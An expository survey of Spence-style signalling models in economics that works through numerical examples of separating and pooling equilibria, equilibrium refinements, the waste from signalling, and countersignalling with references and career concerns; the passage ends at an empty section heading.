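# How signalling equilibria break down in Spence-style models: countersignalling, waiting games and private monitoring

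## Spence's model and what separation depends on

In economics, signalling means taking a costly action to convey information that the other side of a transaction cannot check directly. A job applicant usually knows more than an employer about how productive she will be, and the owner of a private company knows more than outside investors about what it is worth. Anyone can claim to be good, so the claim alone is weak evidence. An action is stronger evidence if it is worthwhile for a good applicant but too costly for a bad one. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gave the idea its standard form by modelling education as a signal of ability in the labour market. Economists have since used the same kind of model for advertising, bargaining, share issues and the conduct of central banks.

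The best-known outcome of Spence's model is a separating equilibrium, in which workers of different ability choose different amounts of education, so employers can tell them apart. Many later papers study how this outcome fails when an assumption of the model changes. The most able workers may choose not to signal. Employers may hire before the signal is complete, a sender may not know how others have judged her, and a new technology may make the signal easy for everyone to send.

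### The job market as a game

Spence treats hiring as an investment under uncertainty. An employer does not know an applicant's productivity when hiring and may need months to learn it, but can observe some of the applicant's characteristics. Spence uses "indices" for characteristics the applicant cannot change, such as age or sex, and "signals" for those the applicant can change at a cost. His main example of a signal is education.

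In Spence's model, chance first determines a worker's type, which here means her productivity. She learns her type, but employers know only how common each type is in the population. She then chooses how much education to acquire. Several employers see only her education and bid for her. Competition pushes the wage up to the output they expect from her, so on average they make no profit. Her payoff is the wage minus the cost of her education. In the basic version, education has no effect on her productivity. Spence did not think this was true of actual schooling, but the assumption isolates the part of education's reward that comes from signalling.

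Spence described hiring as a loop. Employers offer wages based on their beliefs about workers, and workers decide what to do based on those wages. After hiring one cohort, employers observe how productive its members are, revise their beliefs and offer new wages to the next cohort. An equilibrium is a set of beliefs that the resulting experience never contradicts.

In *Lecture 3* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) gives the modern version of this definition, perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each type's education must be her best choice given the wages on offer. For any level of education that some type chooses, employers must derive their beliefs from workers' behaviour by Bayes' rule, so that the wage equals the average productivity of the people who chose that level. For a level that nobody chooses, Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs. Employers may then believe anything, provided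 that the wage they would pay fits the belief, and this freedom causes most of the trouble.

### Two types of worker

Spence's numerical example is enough for nearly everything that follows. A share p of workers are low types, who each produce 1, and the rest are high types, who each produce 2. An amount e of education costs a low type e and a high type e/2, counting effort and boredom as well as fees.

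Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least e* units of education is a high type and that everyone else is a low type. They pay 2 at or above e* and 1 below it. No worker will then choose anything other than 0 or e*, since education short of the threshold earns nothing and education beyond it earns nothing more. A low type stays at zero if

1 ≥ 2 − e*, that is, if e* ≥ 1.

A high type goes to the threshold if

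2 − e*/2 ≥ 1, that is, if e* ≤ 2.

Any threshold e* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two types. Low types get no education and earn 1, high types get e* and earn 2, and employers find their beliefs confirmed every year.

The separating equilibrium with the least signalling has e* = 1. Economists call it the Riley outcome, after John Riley. At this threshold the low type is indifferent about imitating (2 − 1 = 1), and by convention she does not. The high type's payoff is 2 − 1/2 = 1.5. Higher thresholds make high types worse off without benefiting anyone. At e* = 1.9, a high type's payoff is only 1.05, and employers learn no more than they would at 1.

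Spence pointed out that, because the model has so many equilibria, men and women can face different education thresholds even if employers are not prejudiced and both groups have the same distribution of productivity and the same costs of education. Employers can see an applicant's sex, so each group can have its own threshold, say 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women. Able women then have to study longer than able men for the same wage, and employers never see evidence against these thresholds.

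There are also pooling equilibria, in which both types choose the same education and employers pay them their average. If nobody acquires any, the wage is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − p.

Employers can sustain pooling at zero education by believing that any applicant with education is a low type. Since no applicant has education, this belief is never tested. Both types can also pool at a positive level of education, as long as it does not exceed 1 − p. Everyone then gets the qualification because employers would take a worker without it for a low type, even though employers cannot use it to distinguish the types.

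Low types are better off pooling at zero education than in the Riley outcome for any value of p, since 2 − p is more than 1. High types are better off pooling when 2 − p exceeds 1.5, or when p is below one half. So if low types are a minority, every worker would be better off in a market without signalling.

### Single crossing

The types choose differently in the separating equilibria because their costs differ. A low type will take one more unit of education only for a wage rise of at least 1, while a high type will take it for 0.5. The general form of this assumption, called the single-crossing condition, is that an extra unit of signal costs a higher type less than a lower type. So whenever a low type is willing to get more education for a higher wage, a high type strictly wants to. The name refers to indifference curves, which connect the combinations of education and wage that a worker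 likes equally well. A low type's curve and a high type's curve cross only once. Spence called the difference in costs the critical assumption. If education cost everyone the same, workers facing the same wages would have no reason to choose differently.

Single crossing is necessary for separation but not sufficient, because the signal must also come in suitable amounts. If courses in the example came only in blocks of three units, a block would cost a high type 1.5 and raise her wage by only 1, so she would not enrol. The opposite failure occurs when the largest available signal is too small. Rasmusen (2005), in *Signalling*, gives an example in which education is all or nothing and costs a worker 8 divided by her ability. With abilities of 2 and 5.5, education would cost a low type 4 and raise her wage by 3.5, so she stays out and the types separate. With abilities of 2 and 12, it would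 still cost her 4 but raise her wage by 10, so she imitates the high type and separation is impossible, even though single crossing still holds.

### Choosing among the equilibria

A model that allows thresholds anywhere from 1 to 2, and several kinds of pooling as well, predicts rather little. Game theorists responded with refinements, which are rules that discard equilibria resting on implausible beliefs about unexpected actions. The best known is the Intuitive Criterion, which Cho and Kreps proposed in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). It tests an equilibrium using a level of education that nobody chooses in it. The first step identifies which types could gain by switching to that level if employers responded with the most favourable wage that any belief could justify. The second step restricts employers to believing that only those types would switch. The equilibrium fails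 if one of those types would then gain even under the least favourable belief that remains.

The Riley outcome is the only separating equilibrium that passes the test. No low type would acquire more than one unit, since even a wage of 2 would leave her with less than 1. Employers must therefore attribute any e above 1 to a high type, so high types have no reason to choose 1.9 or even 1.1.

More surprisingly, the criterion also removes pooling. Suppose p = 0.2, so everyone earns 1.8 with no education, and one worker unexpectedly acquires e = 0.3.

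1. The best wage she could hope for is 2. A low type would then have 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, which is less than the 1.8 she already gets. A high type would have 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, which is more. Only the high type could gain.
2. Employers who follow this reasoning conclude that the worker is a high type, and pay her 2. She does gain, by 0.05, so pooling fails the test.

The argument holds for any p above zero, not only 0.2, because an amount of education between p and 2p is too costly for the low type but worthwhile for the high type. The same argument rules out pooling at a positive level of education if the additional education is measured from that level. With two types, only the Riley outcome survives.

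With three types the Intuitive Criterion is much weaker. Suppose productivities are 1, 2 and 3, the cost of e units of education is e divided by productivity, and the shares of the three types are 35, 20 and 45 per cent. In one equilibrium, the low and middle types both skip education and earn their average productivity, 1.36, while high types acquire 3.27 units. The criterion does not eliminate this equilibrium, although one would expect the middle types to separate from the low types. Employers can rule out a low type only if a deviating worker acquires more than about 1.64 units, because with less than that even a low type might gain if they paid her 3. But a middle type who acquires that much can count on a wage of only 2, which leaves her with less than 1.18 after the cost of education, compared with 1.36 if she skips it.

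For this reason applied work more often relies on a stricter rule called D1, which builds on the divine equilibrium introduced by Banks and Sobel (1987) in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*. Under D1, if every wage that would make one type willing to deviate would make another type strictly prefer to, employers must assign zero probability to the first type when they see that deviation. In the three-type case, any wage that would draw a low type to a small amount of education would draw a middle type more strongly. Employers therefore rule out the low type and pay at least 2, so the middle type leaves the pool. More generally, Cho and Sobel (1990) proved in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games* that only one outcome survives D1 if all types agree on which responses are better, employers value higher types more, and single crossing holds. This is the Riley outcome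 wherever full separation is possible. Where an upper limit on the signal prevents full separation, the highest types pool and the others separate.

### The Stiglitz critique

When low types are very rare, a high type loses little from pooling. At p = 0.01, the pooled wage is 1.99, which is 0.01 less than she would earn if there were no low types. The Intuitive Criterion and D1 still rule out pooling and select the Riley outcome, in which her payoff is 1.5. Her payoff stays at 1.5 however small the share of low types becomes, then jumps to 2 at p = 0, where there is nobody to distinguish herself from.

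The objection goes back to Joseph Stiglitz, and Cho and Kreps reported it in their own article, where they conceded that "the Intuitive Criterion is not completely intuitive". The difficulty goes beyond the odd limit and also appears in the earlier example with p = 0.2 and a deviation to 0.3 units. Under the criterion, employers conclude that a worker with 0.3 units is a high type. But if all high types are expected to acquire 0.3 units, a worker with no education must be a low type, and employers should pay her 1 instead of 1.8. The low type would then do better to acquire 0.3 units herself, which would give her 1.7. Once both types have moved, employers can no longer tell them apart and pay the average wage of 1.8. After the 0.15 cost of education, the high type is left with 1.65, less than the 1.8 she would have received had everyone stayed at zero. The argument against pooling changes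 employers' beliefs about the unexpected action but not their beliefs about the usual one, and the two sets of beliefs cannot both be right.

A related difficulty appears if employers move first, posting combinations of wage and education from which workers choose. With p = 0.2, an employer who offers everyone 1.8 is vulnerable to a rival who offers 1.95 for a quarter of a unit of education. High types accept the rival's offer and low types do not, which leaves the first employer overpaying the low types. The separating contracts are vulnerable too, because an employer could offer everyone 1.75 with no education required, attract both types and make a profit. Rasmusen shows that a similar market, with nine high types to one low, has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Whichever side moves first, the Riley outcome therefore seems a much less secure prediction when low types are few than when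 they are many.

Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite tried to repair the logic in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (1993). Older rules test an equilibrium against isolated deviations. Their proposal, undefeated equilibrium, tests it against other complete equilibria, in which all beliefs are consistent with one another. Several equilibria often pass this test. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, develops the idea into a rule that selects a single equilibrium in Spence's model. The sender moves first, so employers should expect each type to aim for the equilibrium that gives her a higher payoff. One equilibrium is "more persuasive" than another if the types who prefer it would switch to it and if, once they have switched, the remaining types who use the same signal in it would want to follow.

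In the two-type example, Zeng's criterion selects the outcome the high type prefers. Low types get no education in either outcome, so the criterion only determines whether high types get any. It selects pooling when p is at most one half and the Riley outcome when p is greater. A tiny share of low types therefore no longer lowers the high type's payoff by half a unit, and that payoff rises smoothly to 2 as p falls to zero.

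The three-type market shows what the clause about following adds. Full pooling gives every type a payoff of 2.1. In another equilibrium, the low type gets no education and the middle and high types share a moderate level, with payoffs of 1 for the low type, 1.85 for the middle and 2.13 for the high. (The paper prints 1.1 units for the shared level, but only a level of about 1.69 fits its payoffs and keeps low types out.) The high type slightly prefers this equilibrium to pooling, but the middle type does not. Once high types leave the pool, however, a worker with no education must be low or middle and earns 1.36, so the middle type does better by following them. Zeng proves that in games of this kind, with single crossing and a continuous range of signals, the most persuasive equilibrium is the one that is best for the highest type, with ties broken in favour of the next highest, and so on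 down.

Real employers may not reason like this. The rule strongly favours the high type. At p = 0.6 it selects signalling because high types gain 0.1 each from it, although low types lose 0.4 each. In some games outside Spence's class of models, two equilibria are each more persuasive than the other, and the rule cannot be used to choose between them. A learning model by Nöldeke and Samuelson (1997), which Zeng cites, offers some support for the rule. In that model, the outcome that the high type prefers is always among those that persist in the long run, while the Riley outcome may not be. *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry* (Schmidt and Buell, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants made decisions in a setting where a firm knows more than an outside investor. The Intuitive Criterion predicted their choices poorly, and undefeated equilibrium did better. This is only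 one experiment, and it comes from operations management, but it is evidence against assuming that people will naturally play the Riley outcome.

### What signalling wastes

In the example, total output is 2 − p per worker whether or not anybody signals, because knowing a worker's type changes what employers pay her but not what she produces. All the education acquired in the Riley outcome is therefore a loss to the economy of 1/2 per high type, or (1 − p)/2 averaged over all workers.

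| Share of low types, p | Payoff to every worker, pooled | Low type, Riley | High type, Riley | Surplus lost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

In the last row, high types gain 0.3 each from signalling, but there is still a net loss because low types, who make up four-fifths of workers, lose 0.2 each. Spence stressed this gap between private and social returns. Education looks productive to the person who buys it and to an outsider who compares wages, but in the model it does not raise output.

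He also accepted the obvious reply that a society has to put the right people in the right jobs, and that education may help it do so. Rasmusen adds that signalling can keep talented people from drifting into jobs where they produce less but where employers already know their talent, and that if ability is partly a matter of effort, the prospect of proving it encourages people to acquire it. The waste therefore has to be weighed against the value of the information, which requires some idea of how large the waste is.

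*How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) finds that every worker in a separating equilibrium spends half of her wage on education, under the following assumptions. Types run continuously upwards from zero, a worker of type θ produces θ, and an amount a of education costs her a/θ. Each type has her own level of education, A(θ). A worker who pretends to be slightly more productive than she is gains one unit of wage for each unit of pretended productivity, and the extra education costs her A′(θ)/θ per unit. For her not to want to pretend, the gain and the cost must be equal, so A′(θ) = θ and A(θ) = θ²/2. Her education therefore costs θ/2, which is half of her wage.

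The general formula needs two numbers. Let β be the percentage by which the reward rises when employers think a worker one per cent better, and let σ be the percentage by which the cost of any given signal falls when she really is one per cent better. If both are constant, the share of the gain from being recognised that goes up in signalling costs is

β / (β + σ).

Steeper rewards raise it, because they sharpen the incentive to pass for someone better. A larger cost advantage for high types lowers it, because less signalling is then enough to keep imitators away. The textbook case has β = σ = 1, which gives one half. (The high type of the two-type example also burns half of her gain: recognition is worth 1 to her and she pays 0.5 for it.)

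The share of surplus lost does not depend on the size of the prize or the difficulty of the signal. If education becomes twice as expensive for both types in the example, the Riley level falls from 1 to 1/2 and the high type still spends 1/2. Frankel and Kartik apply this to the debate over whether to make university entrance tests easier or harder. In the model, a change that affects all candidates alike would alter how much they prepare but not the share of surplus lost. A test on which abler students had a larger relative advantage would reduce that share. The distribution of types does not affect it either, so it stays at β/(β + σ) even as the population becomes almost uniform, which is Stiglitz's discontinuity in another setting.

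Competition for a fixed number of places increases the waste from signalling. If N candidates with uniformly distributed types compete for a single prize, and σ is 1, the share lost is (N − 1)/N, which is half with two candidates and nine-tenths with ten. More prizes reduce the waste. If the number of prizes is fixed and the number of similar candidates keeps growing, signalling eventually uses up the whole value of the prizes.

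To find out when the information is worth this price, Frankel and Kartik let employers make use of it. After hiring, a firm decides how much to invest in the worker, and the investment pays off more with a better worker. Under pooling it must choose one level for everybody. Separation then yields more total surplus than pooling if

σ / (β + σ) > (average of θ)^β / (average of θ^β).

The left side is the share of surplus that remains after signalling. The right side is the share that firms could obtain by investing without knowing each worker's productivity, and it falls as workers become more varied. For β = 2, the condition holds when the standard deviation of productivity divided by its mean exceeds √(2/σ). With σ = 2, half the surplus is lost, and the standard deviation must be larger than the mean. With σ = 8, only a fifth is lost, and the standard deviation need only exceed half the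 mean. When workers differ modestly and the signal discriminates weakly between them, pooling is more efficient even when the information has a real use.

The authors acknowledge that these results concern only full separation, and that equilibria with some pooling can waste less. They also note that difficulty is irrelevant only when the cost is the product of two factors, one for the signal and one for the type, and that any skills education imparts have to be counted separately.

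### The assumptions behind separation

Employers in Spence's model observe only education, whereas real employers also have references, interviews and, eventually, the work itself. Rasmusen reports a related objection by Layard and Psacharopoulos (1974), who noted that wage differences between levels of education grow with age, although a signal ought to matter less once an employer has watched someone work for ten years. They also noted that dropouts earn as high a rate of return on their schooling as people who finish, which is evidence against the diploma being the signal but not against years of study being the signal. These findings don't refute the model's logic, but they suggest that signalling is at most part of what schooling does. Extra information can also change the model's results, since it can let some forms of pooling survive the refinements that eliminate them when employers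 see only education.

In Spence's model, the worker can also commit to a level of education. She chooses it and completes it before any employer makes an offer. This assumption is doubtful wherever employers can approach students in the middle of a course.

Because education is public in Spence's model, a worker also knows exactly what employers have seen and can work out what they conclude about her. If employers saw only a noisy signal of her choice, and she could not observe that signal, she would have to guess what they thought of her, and workers who had made different choices would guess differently.

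Finally, separation depends on the signal costing different types different amounts. If education cost both types e, a low type would stay out only at thresholds of 1 or more and a high type would acquire it only at thresholds of 1 or less, so separation would be possible only at exactly 1, where both types are indifferent. A fall in cost that preserves the high types' relative advantage does not prevent separation as long as people can signal more to make up for it. For example, halving both types' costs doubles the Riley level. But if nobody could acquire more than one unit of education, any fall in the low type's cost below 1 per unit would make the full unit worthwhile for her too, and employers could no longer tell her from a high type.

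## Countersignalling: when the best applicants do not signal

*Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) changes one assumption of Spence's model. Besides the signal, the employer receives extra information, which is noisy evidence about the applicant's type. This evidence arrives whatever the applicant does, and she does not know what it contains. The standard example is a reference from a former boss.

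This one change permits countersignalling, in which medium types signal while high types choose the same low signal as low types. Feltovich and colleagues give everyday examples: the newly rich flaunt their wealth while the old rich do not, mediocre students answer easy questions that the best students leave alone, and people of average reputation rebut accusations that a highly respected person ignores. Each example could have another explanation, but Spence's model rules them all out, because under single crossing a higher type never signals less than a lower one.

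### The interview

An applicant is deciding whether to mention her good school grades in a job interview. Low types produce 400, medium types 700 and high types 900, and there are as many low types as high types. The school grades leniently, so medium and high types both have good grades and can mention them at no cost. Low types would have to lie, which would cost them at least 300 because they might be caught. The employer will also hear from the applicant's old boss, who always gives low types a bad reference and high types a good one. Medium types are equally likely to get either.

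Suppose the employer expects only medium types to mention their grades, and so pays 700 to anyone who does. An applicant who keeps quiet must then be low or high, and the reference settles which. A medium type who kept quiet would expect

½ × 900 + ½ × 400 = 650,

so she mentions her grades. A high type knows that her reference will be good. She gets 900 by keeping quiet and only 700 by speaking, so she keeps quiet. A low type gets 400 either way at best, and has no reason to lie. Everyone behaves as the employer expected, and this is an equilibrium.

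The equilibrium holds for a range of payoffs. Medium types would still signal if good grades cost them up to 50. High types would stay silent even if signalling gave them a direct benefit of up to 200, so avoiding its cost is not their only reason for silence. Silence shows that an applicant is not worried about her reference, and medium types would do worse by imitating it.

References this accurate are rare. Suppose instead that a quarter of low types get good references and a quarter of high types get bad ones. A silent applicant with a bad reference is now worth ¾ × 400 + ¼ × 900 = 525 on average, and one with a good reference is worth 775. A high type who keeps quiet expects

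¼ × 525 + ¾ × 775 = 712.5,

which is still more than 700. The margin is thin, though. If references are wrong with probability ε, a silent high type expects 900 − 1,000ε(1 − ε), and she would do better to mention her grades once ε passes about 0.28.

The following table gives the wage that each type expects from silence, when employers believe that only medium types speak. Speaking brings 700 throughout.

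| Type | No references | References wrong 25% of the time | Accurate references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 650 | 587.5 | 400 |
| Medium | 650 | 650 | 650 |
| High | 650 | 712.5 | 900 |

Without references, every type gains 50 from signalling, before costs. The signal costs high types no more than medium types, so high types signal whenever medium types do, and the countersignalling equilibrium breaks down. With noisy references, the gain is 112.5 for a low type, 50 for a medium type and −12.5 for a high type. Costs still satisfy single crossing, but the benefit of signalling now falls as type rises, and this can outweigh the high type's cost advantage.

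The model assumes that the applicant doesn't know what the reference contains. This matters because, if she and the employer had both read it beforehand, it would only have changed the employer's starting estimate of her, and Spence's model would apply from there. Feltovich and colleagues consider this assumption harmless because an employer nearly always knows something that the applicant cannot be sure of.

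### A full range of signals

In the interview, an applicant can only speak or keep quiet. Someone choosing a car or a degree has many levels to pick from, but high types still can't set themselves apart with a modest level of their own. Employers would pay 900 to anyone at a level that only high types chose, so if that level cost less than the medium types' signal, medium types would move there too. Medium types stay away from the bottom level because low types are there, and a bad reference could get them mistaken for low types. High types therefore have to pool with low types if they want to avoid an expensive signal.

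The reverse pattern, with low and high types signalling more than medium types, is impossible. If a low type found the higher signal worth sending, a medium type would want to send it even more, since she would expect a better reference and find the signal easier to send.

Feltovich and colleagues give two sets of conditions for countersignalling. One set, in their Proposition 2, concerns the wages w(L), w(M) and w(H) that low, medium and high types expect if employers think they belong to a pool of low and high types. A countersignalling equilibrium exists if w(L) and w(M) are small enough and w(H) is large enough. Medium types then signal to avoid the low wage they would expect in the pool, while high types expect a high enough wage there without signalling.

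Proposition 3 restates this in terms of the references themselves. Let g(x|q) be the probability density of reference x for type q. A countersignalling equilibrium exists if

∫ |g(x|L) − g(x|M)| dx and ∫ g(x|L) g(x|H) dx

are both small enough. The first integral is small when medium types get much the same references as low types, and the second is small when low and high types rarely get the same ones. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the interview, a medium type's references resemble a high type's as much as a low type's, and the equilibrium still exists.

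In a version with a continuous signal and the same productivities and 25 per cent error rate, a signal of size s costs a low type s, a medium type 0.4s and a high type 0.32s. In the Riley outcome, medium types need a signal of 300 to deter low types from imitating them, and high types need 800 to deter medium types. In the countersignalling equilibrium, low types expect 587.5 without signalling, so medium types need a signal of only 112.5 to deter them.

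| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal, Riley outcome | 0 | 300 | 800 |
| Payoff, Riley outcome | 400 | 580 | 644 |
| Signal, countersignalling | 0 | 112.5 | 0 |
| Payoff, countersignalling | 587.5 | 655 | 712.5 |

An upper limit on the signal favours countersignalling. Grades have such a limit, since a student with straight A's cannot do better. If the limit in this example were 500, high types could not reach the 800 needed for full separation, but medium types could still reach the 112.5 needed for countersignalling.

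Feltovich and colleagues also work out a case with a continuum of types, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An applicant of type q has productivity q, and a signal s costs her s/q³. The employer sees her productivity plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of ¼. In the Riley outcome, she chooses s = q⁴/4, which costs her q/4 and leaves her with 3q/4. In the countersignalling equilibrium, only types between about 0.521 and 0.961 follow that schedule, and everyone above or below them chooses zero.

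The two cut-offs are the types at which the expected wage from silence equals 3q/4, the expected payoff from signalling. The weakest types do better by staying silent, because they share the zero signal with some excellent workers. The wage from silence rises slowly with type at first, since most silent workers are weak, and above 0.521 signalling pays more. Near the top, the wage from silence rises quickly as the risk of being taken for a weak worker fades, and at 0.961 it again equals the payoff from signalling. A worker at this upper cut-off expects about 0.721 from either choice. (The paper prints 0.728, which does not fit its own indifference condition.) If she stays silent, employers therefore rate her, on average, above many workers who signal. Only the top 4 per cent countersignal in this example, which fits the idea that countersignalling is confined to the very best.

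Chen, Ishida and Suen (2022), in *Signaling Under Double-Crossing Preferences*, treat such cases more generally. In their leading example, a worker takes a test that better workers are more likely to pass. If she passes, she earns a fixed amount. If she fails, her pay depends on her reputation. The rise in reputation that would compensate type θ for a little more of signal a is

(γ/θ + a) / (λ × her probability of failing),

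where γ and λ are constants. At low levels of the signal, the term γ/θ matters most and better workers need less compensation, as in Spence. At high levels a matters most, and better workers need more, because they are less likely to fail and so less likely to need their reputation. Two types' indifference curves then cross twice instead of once.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with a continuum of types, any equilibrium of this kind that survives D1 has the same shape. The lowest types may reveal themselves. Above a threshold, types pool in pairs of one stronger and one weaker type, and the signal rises with type to a peak and then falls. The very best therefore need not pool with the very worst, unlike in the three-type model. With a finite number of types, Chen, Ishida and Suen (2022), in *Signaling under Double-Crossing Preferences*, find that types at the upper end must share their signals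 with lower types, while some types in the middle may separate.

### Which equilibrium?

The model of Feltovich and colleagues allows countersignalling but does not predict it, because fully separating equilibria also exist, whatever the references are like. In these equilibria every type chooses a different signal, so employers can infer an applicant's type from the signal alone and have no use for a reference.

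The interview with accurate references is an exception. Suppose that medium and high types both mention their grades and only low types keep quiet. Employers then don't expect to see a silent applicant with a good reference, because low types never get one. A medium type who kept quiet would get a bad reference half the time and be paid 400. Even if a good reference brought her 900, she would average only 650, and she already gets at least 700. Only a high type could gain from silence, so under the Intuitive Criterion employers must pay a silent applicant with a good reference 900, and high types stop mentioning their grades. But if even a few low types get good references, employers do expect to see some such applicants. They can take them for low types, and the equilibrium in which medium and high types both mention their grades survives.

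Extra information can also allow pooling to survive the Intuitive Criterion, which ruled out every pooling equilibrium in the earlier example. There, the two types produce 1 and 2, and e units of education cost them e and e/2. Suppose half the workers are low types and references are right 80 per cent of the time. If nobody acquires education, a high type expects 1.68 and a low type 1.32. To prove she is not a low type, a high type would have to acquire 0.68 units, enough that a low type would not want them even at a wage of 2. That would leave her with 1.66, slightly less than she expects without education, so pooling survives. References raise what high types expect in the pool, so they gain less by leaving it. References also lower what low types expect there, which makes low types willing to acquire more education to pass as high types, so high types need more to set themselves apart.

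The separating equilibria in Feltovich and colleagues' model also survive the Intuitive Criterion, but they can fail stricter refinements. Feltovich and colleagues argued in a footnote that refinements would not eliminate these equilibria, since they don't depend on the extra information. But Daley and Green (2014), in *Market signaling with grades*, find that separating equilibria fail refinements based on strategic stability if the extra information is informative enough relative to the differences in signalling costs.

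The same two-type example shows why. In the Riley outcome, a high type acquires one unit of education and is left with a payoff of 1.5. Suppose a worker acquires only 0.9. A high type would gain from this if employers were at least 94 per cent sure, before reading the reference, that she was a high type. A low type would gain only if employers were about 97 per cent sure, because she expects her reference to count against her. Under D1, employers must then conclude that the worker is a high type, so high types cut back and the Riley outcome, which refinements would otherwise select, does not survive. With these costs, this happens whenever references are right more than about 72 per cent of the time.

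Feltovich and colleagues also describe "counter-countersignalling", in which a fourth type, at least as good as the high type, can signal at no cost. This type sends a signal so large that nobody would copy it, and the other three types behave as before. In other versions, the very best types might choose the medium types' signal. In some equilibria, some high types signal and others of the same ability don't. If part of the extra information is public, the same type may signal with one public record but not with another. The theory is therefore rather hard to refute, since almost any mixture of behaviour at the top fits some version of it. A convincing test has to control what the extra information is, as Feltovich and colleagues did in a laboratory experiment.

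### When a dearer signal brings more signalling

High types can countersignal only if medium types send the signal. If the signal becomes too burdensome for medium types, high types can no longer stand out by not sending it.

Suppose that, in the interview with accurate references, medium types are twice as common as either of the other types. The school then raises its standards, so that good grades cost a medium type 150 in effort and a high type 50, while low types still face a cost of at least 300. In the old equilibrium, a medium type would now net 550 with good grades but expect 650 without them, so that equilibrium no longer exists. In one new equilibrium, medium and high types both earn good grades. Employers pay applicants with good grades 800 if the reference is good and 700 if it is bad. They pay an applicant without good grades 400 after a bad reference and 700 after a good one,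 which leads them to take her for a medium type. Both types do better with good grades, since a medium type expects 600 rather than 550 and a high type gets 750 rather than 700. The share of applicants who send the signal therefore rises from a half to three-quarters, even though the signal costs more.

Feltovich and colleagues apply the idea to teaching, where a harder assignment can "challenge" able students who would not bother with an easy one. *False Modesty* has a related result about people who can prove good news about themselves at no cost. If the standard for the news is easy enough to meet, or if others already think well of them, there is an equilibrium in which some or all of them keep the news to themselves. If the standard is difficult enough, everyone with good news discloses it in the only equilibrium.

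### Who gains and who loses

In the table with continuous signals, every type does better in the countersignalling equilibrium than in the Riley outcome. Feltovich and colleagues prove a general version of this result in their Proposition 4. If the countersignalling equilibrium with the least signalling survives the Intuitive Criterion, every type of sender strictly prefers it to every equilibrium in which signals rise with type throughout.

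Low types gain because they share a pool with high types. This makes them less eager to imitate medium types, who can therefore deter them with a smaller signal. High types do at least as well as in the Riley outcome. If they did worse, a high type could send her Riley signal instead, and employers would recognise her because medium types are now too well off to copy it. The countersignalling equilibrium would then fail the test.

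The converse is false. If the signal in the example costs a high type 0.3 per unit instead of 0.32, she still prefers countersignalling, which gives her 712.5, to the Riley outcome, which gives her 660. But a medium type, who gets 655 in the countersignalling equilibrium, would not send a signal above 612.5 even to be paid 900. A high type could send one just above that level and keep about 716, so the criterion rules out the countersignalling equilibrium even though everyone prefers it to the Riley outcome.

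The proposition also compares countersignalling only with equilibria in which signals rise strictly with type. In the original interview, where applicants can only speak or keep quiet, the alternative is that medium and high types both speak. If references are wrong 25 per cent of the time and medium types are twice as common as each of the others, the expected income under this alternative is about 774 for high types, about 763 for medium types and 400 for low types. Under countersignalling it is 712.5, 700 and 587.5. Since grades are free to mention, total income is the same, and countersignalling only moves some of it from high and medium types to low types.

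Employers in the model are indifferent between equilibria because they always pay a worker's expected output. Real employers also have to decide who does which job, and countersignalling deprives them of information they need for this. In the interview with noisy references, a silent applicant with a good reference earns 775, but there is a three-in-four chance that she is worth 900 and a one-in-four chance that she is worth 400. An employer who gave such applicants a demanding job meant only for high types would be wrong a quarter of the time. Risk-averse employers would also dislike this uncertainty. Removing the references could even leave employers better informed, since high types would have to signal again.

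Countersignalling can also be wasteful if the signal is useful in itself. Some education is enjoyable or productive, so a high type might choose a moderate amount of it even if everyone knew her ability. When her ability isn't known, she may forgo that education to avoid looking like a medium type. The best types can therefore signal too little, whereas Spence's model is known for excessive signalling.

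### Applicants who do not know their own ability

In the models so far, workers know their own type exactly. *Signalling with Career Concerns* (Chung and Eső, 2007) reaches a similar pattern of behaviour by dropping that assumption. The agent has only a private estimate θ of the probability that she is talented. She chooses between two free public tests of her talent, one more accurate than the other. The market sees her choice and the result, and pays her its estimate of the probability that she is talented. She then either leaves for a fixed payment K or stays and earns 1 if she is talented and 0 if she isn't. One example in the paper is a young artist choosing between a painting, which is assumed to reveal talent fairly clearly, and an experimental installation, which is assumed to reveal it less clearly.

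Suppose 7/48 of applicants have θ = 1/3, 24/48 have θ = 1/2 and 17/48 have θ = 2/3, and let K = 1/2. The accurate test is right two times out of three, while the other is no better than a coin toss. In equilibrium, only applicants with θ = 1/2 take the accurate test.

- The other two types are talented with a probability of about 0.569 on average, and that is what the market pays anyone who takes the coin-toss test.
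- The market pays someone who takes the accurate test 2/3 after a good result and 1/3 after a bad one. The middle type expects 1/2 from this. She also learns something useful. A good result raises her estimate of her talent to 2/3, so she stays and expects 1/6 more than K. This happens half the time and is worth 1/12 in advance. Her total is 0.583, more than 0.569.
- The top type would expect a wage of about 0.519 from the accurate test. Even a bad result would only lower her estimate to 1/2, so it would give her no reason to leave, and she gains nothing from learning. The bottom type would expect about 0.481, and even a good result would give her no reason to stay. Both prefer the coin toss.

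The most and least promising people don't need the more accurate test because they have already decided whether to stay. Taking it suggests that they are unsure, which lowers what the market will pay them. Chung and Eső prove that whenever agents use both tests, those who choose the less accurate one are at least as good on average, although the least promising agents are always among them. A young artist who chooses an installation is therefore at least as good a prospect on average, but is also more likely to be among the least promising.

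The mechanism differs from that of Feltovich and colleagues, whose high types rely on a reference that arrives whatever they do. Here the evidence depends on the agent's choice, and single crossing does not hold to begin with. The prediction is also firmer, because every equilibrium in which agents use both tests has this form, even without refinements. Chung and Eső (2013), in *Persuasion and learning by countersignaling*, add that under certain conditions countersignalling is the only pure-strategy equilibrium that survives the perfect sequential equilibrium refinement.

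### Extra information without countersignalling

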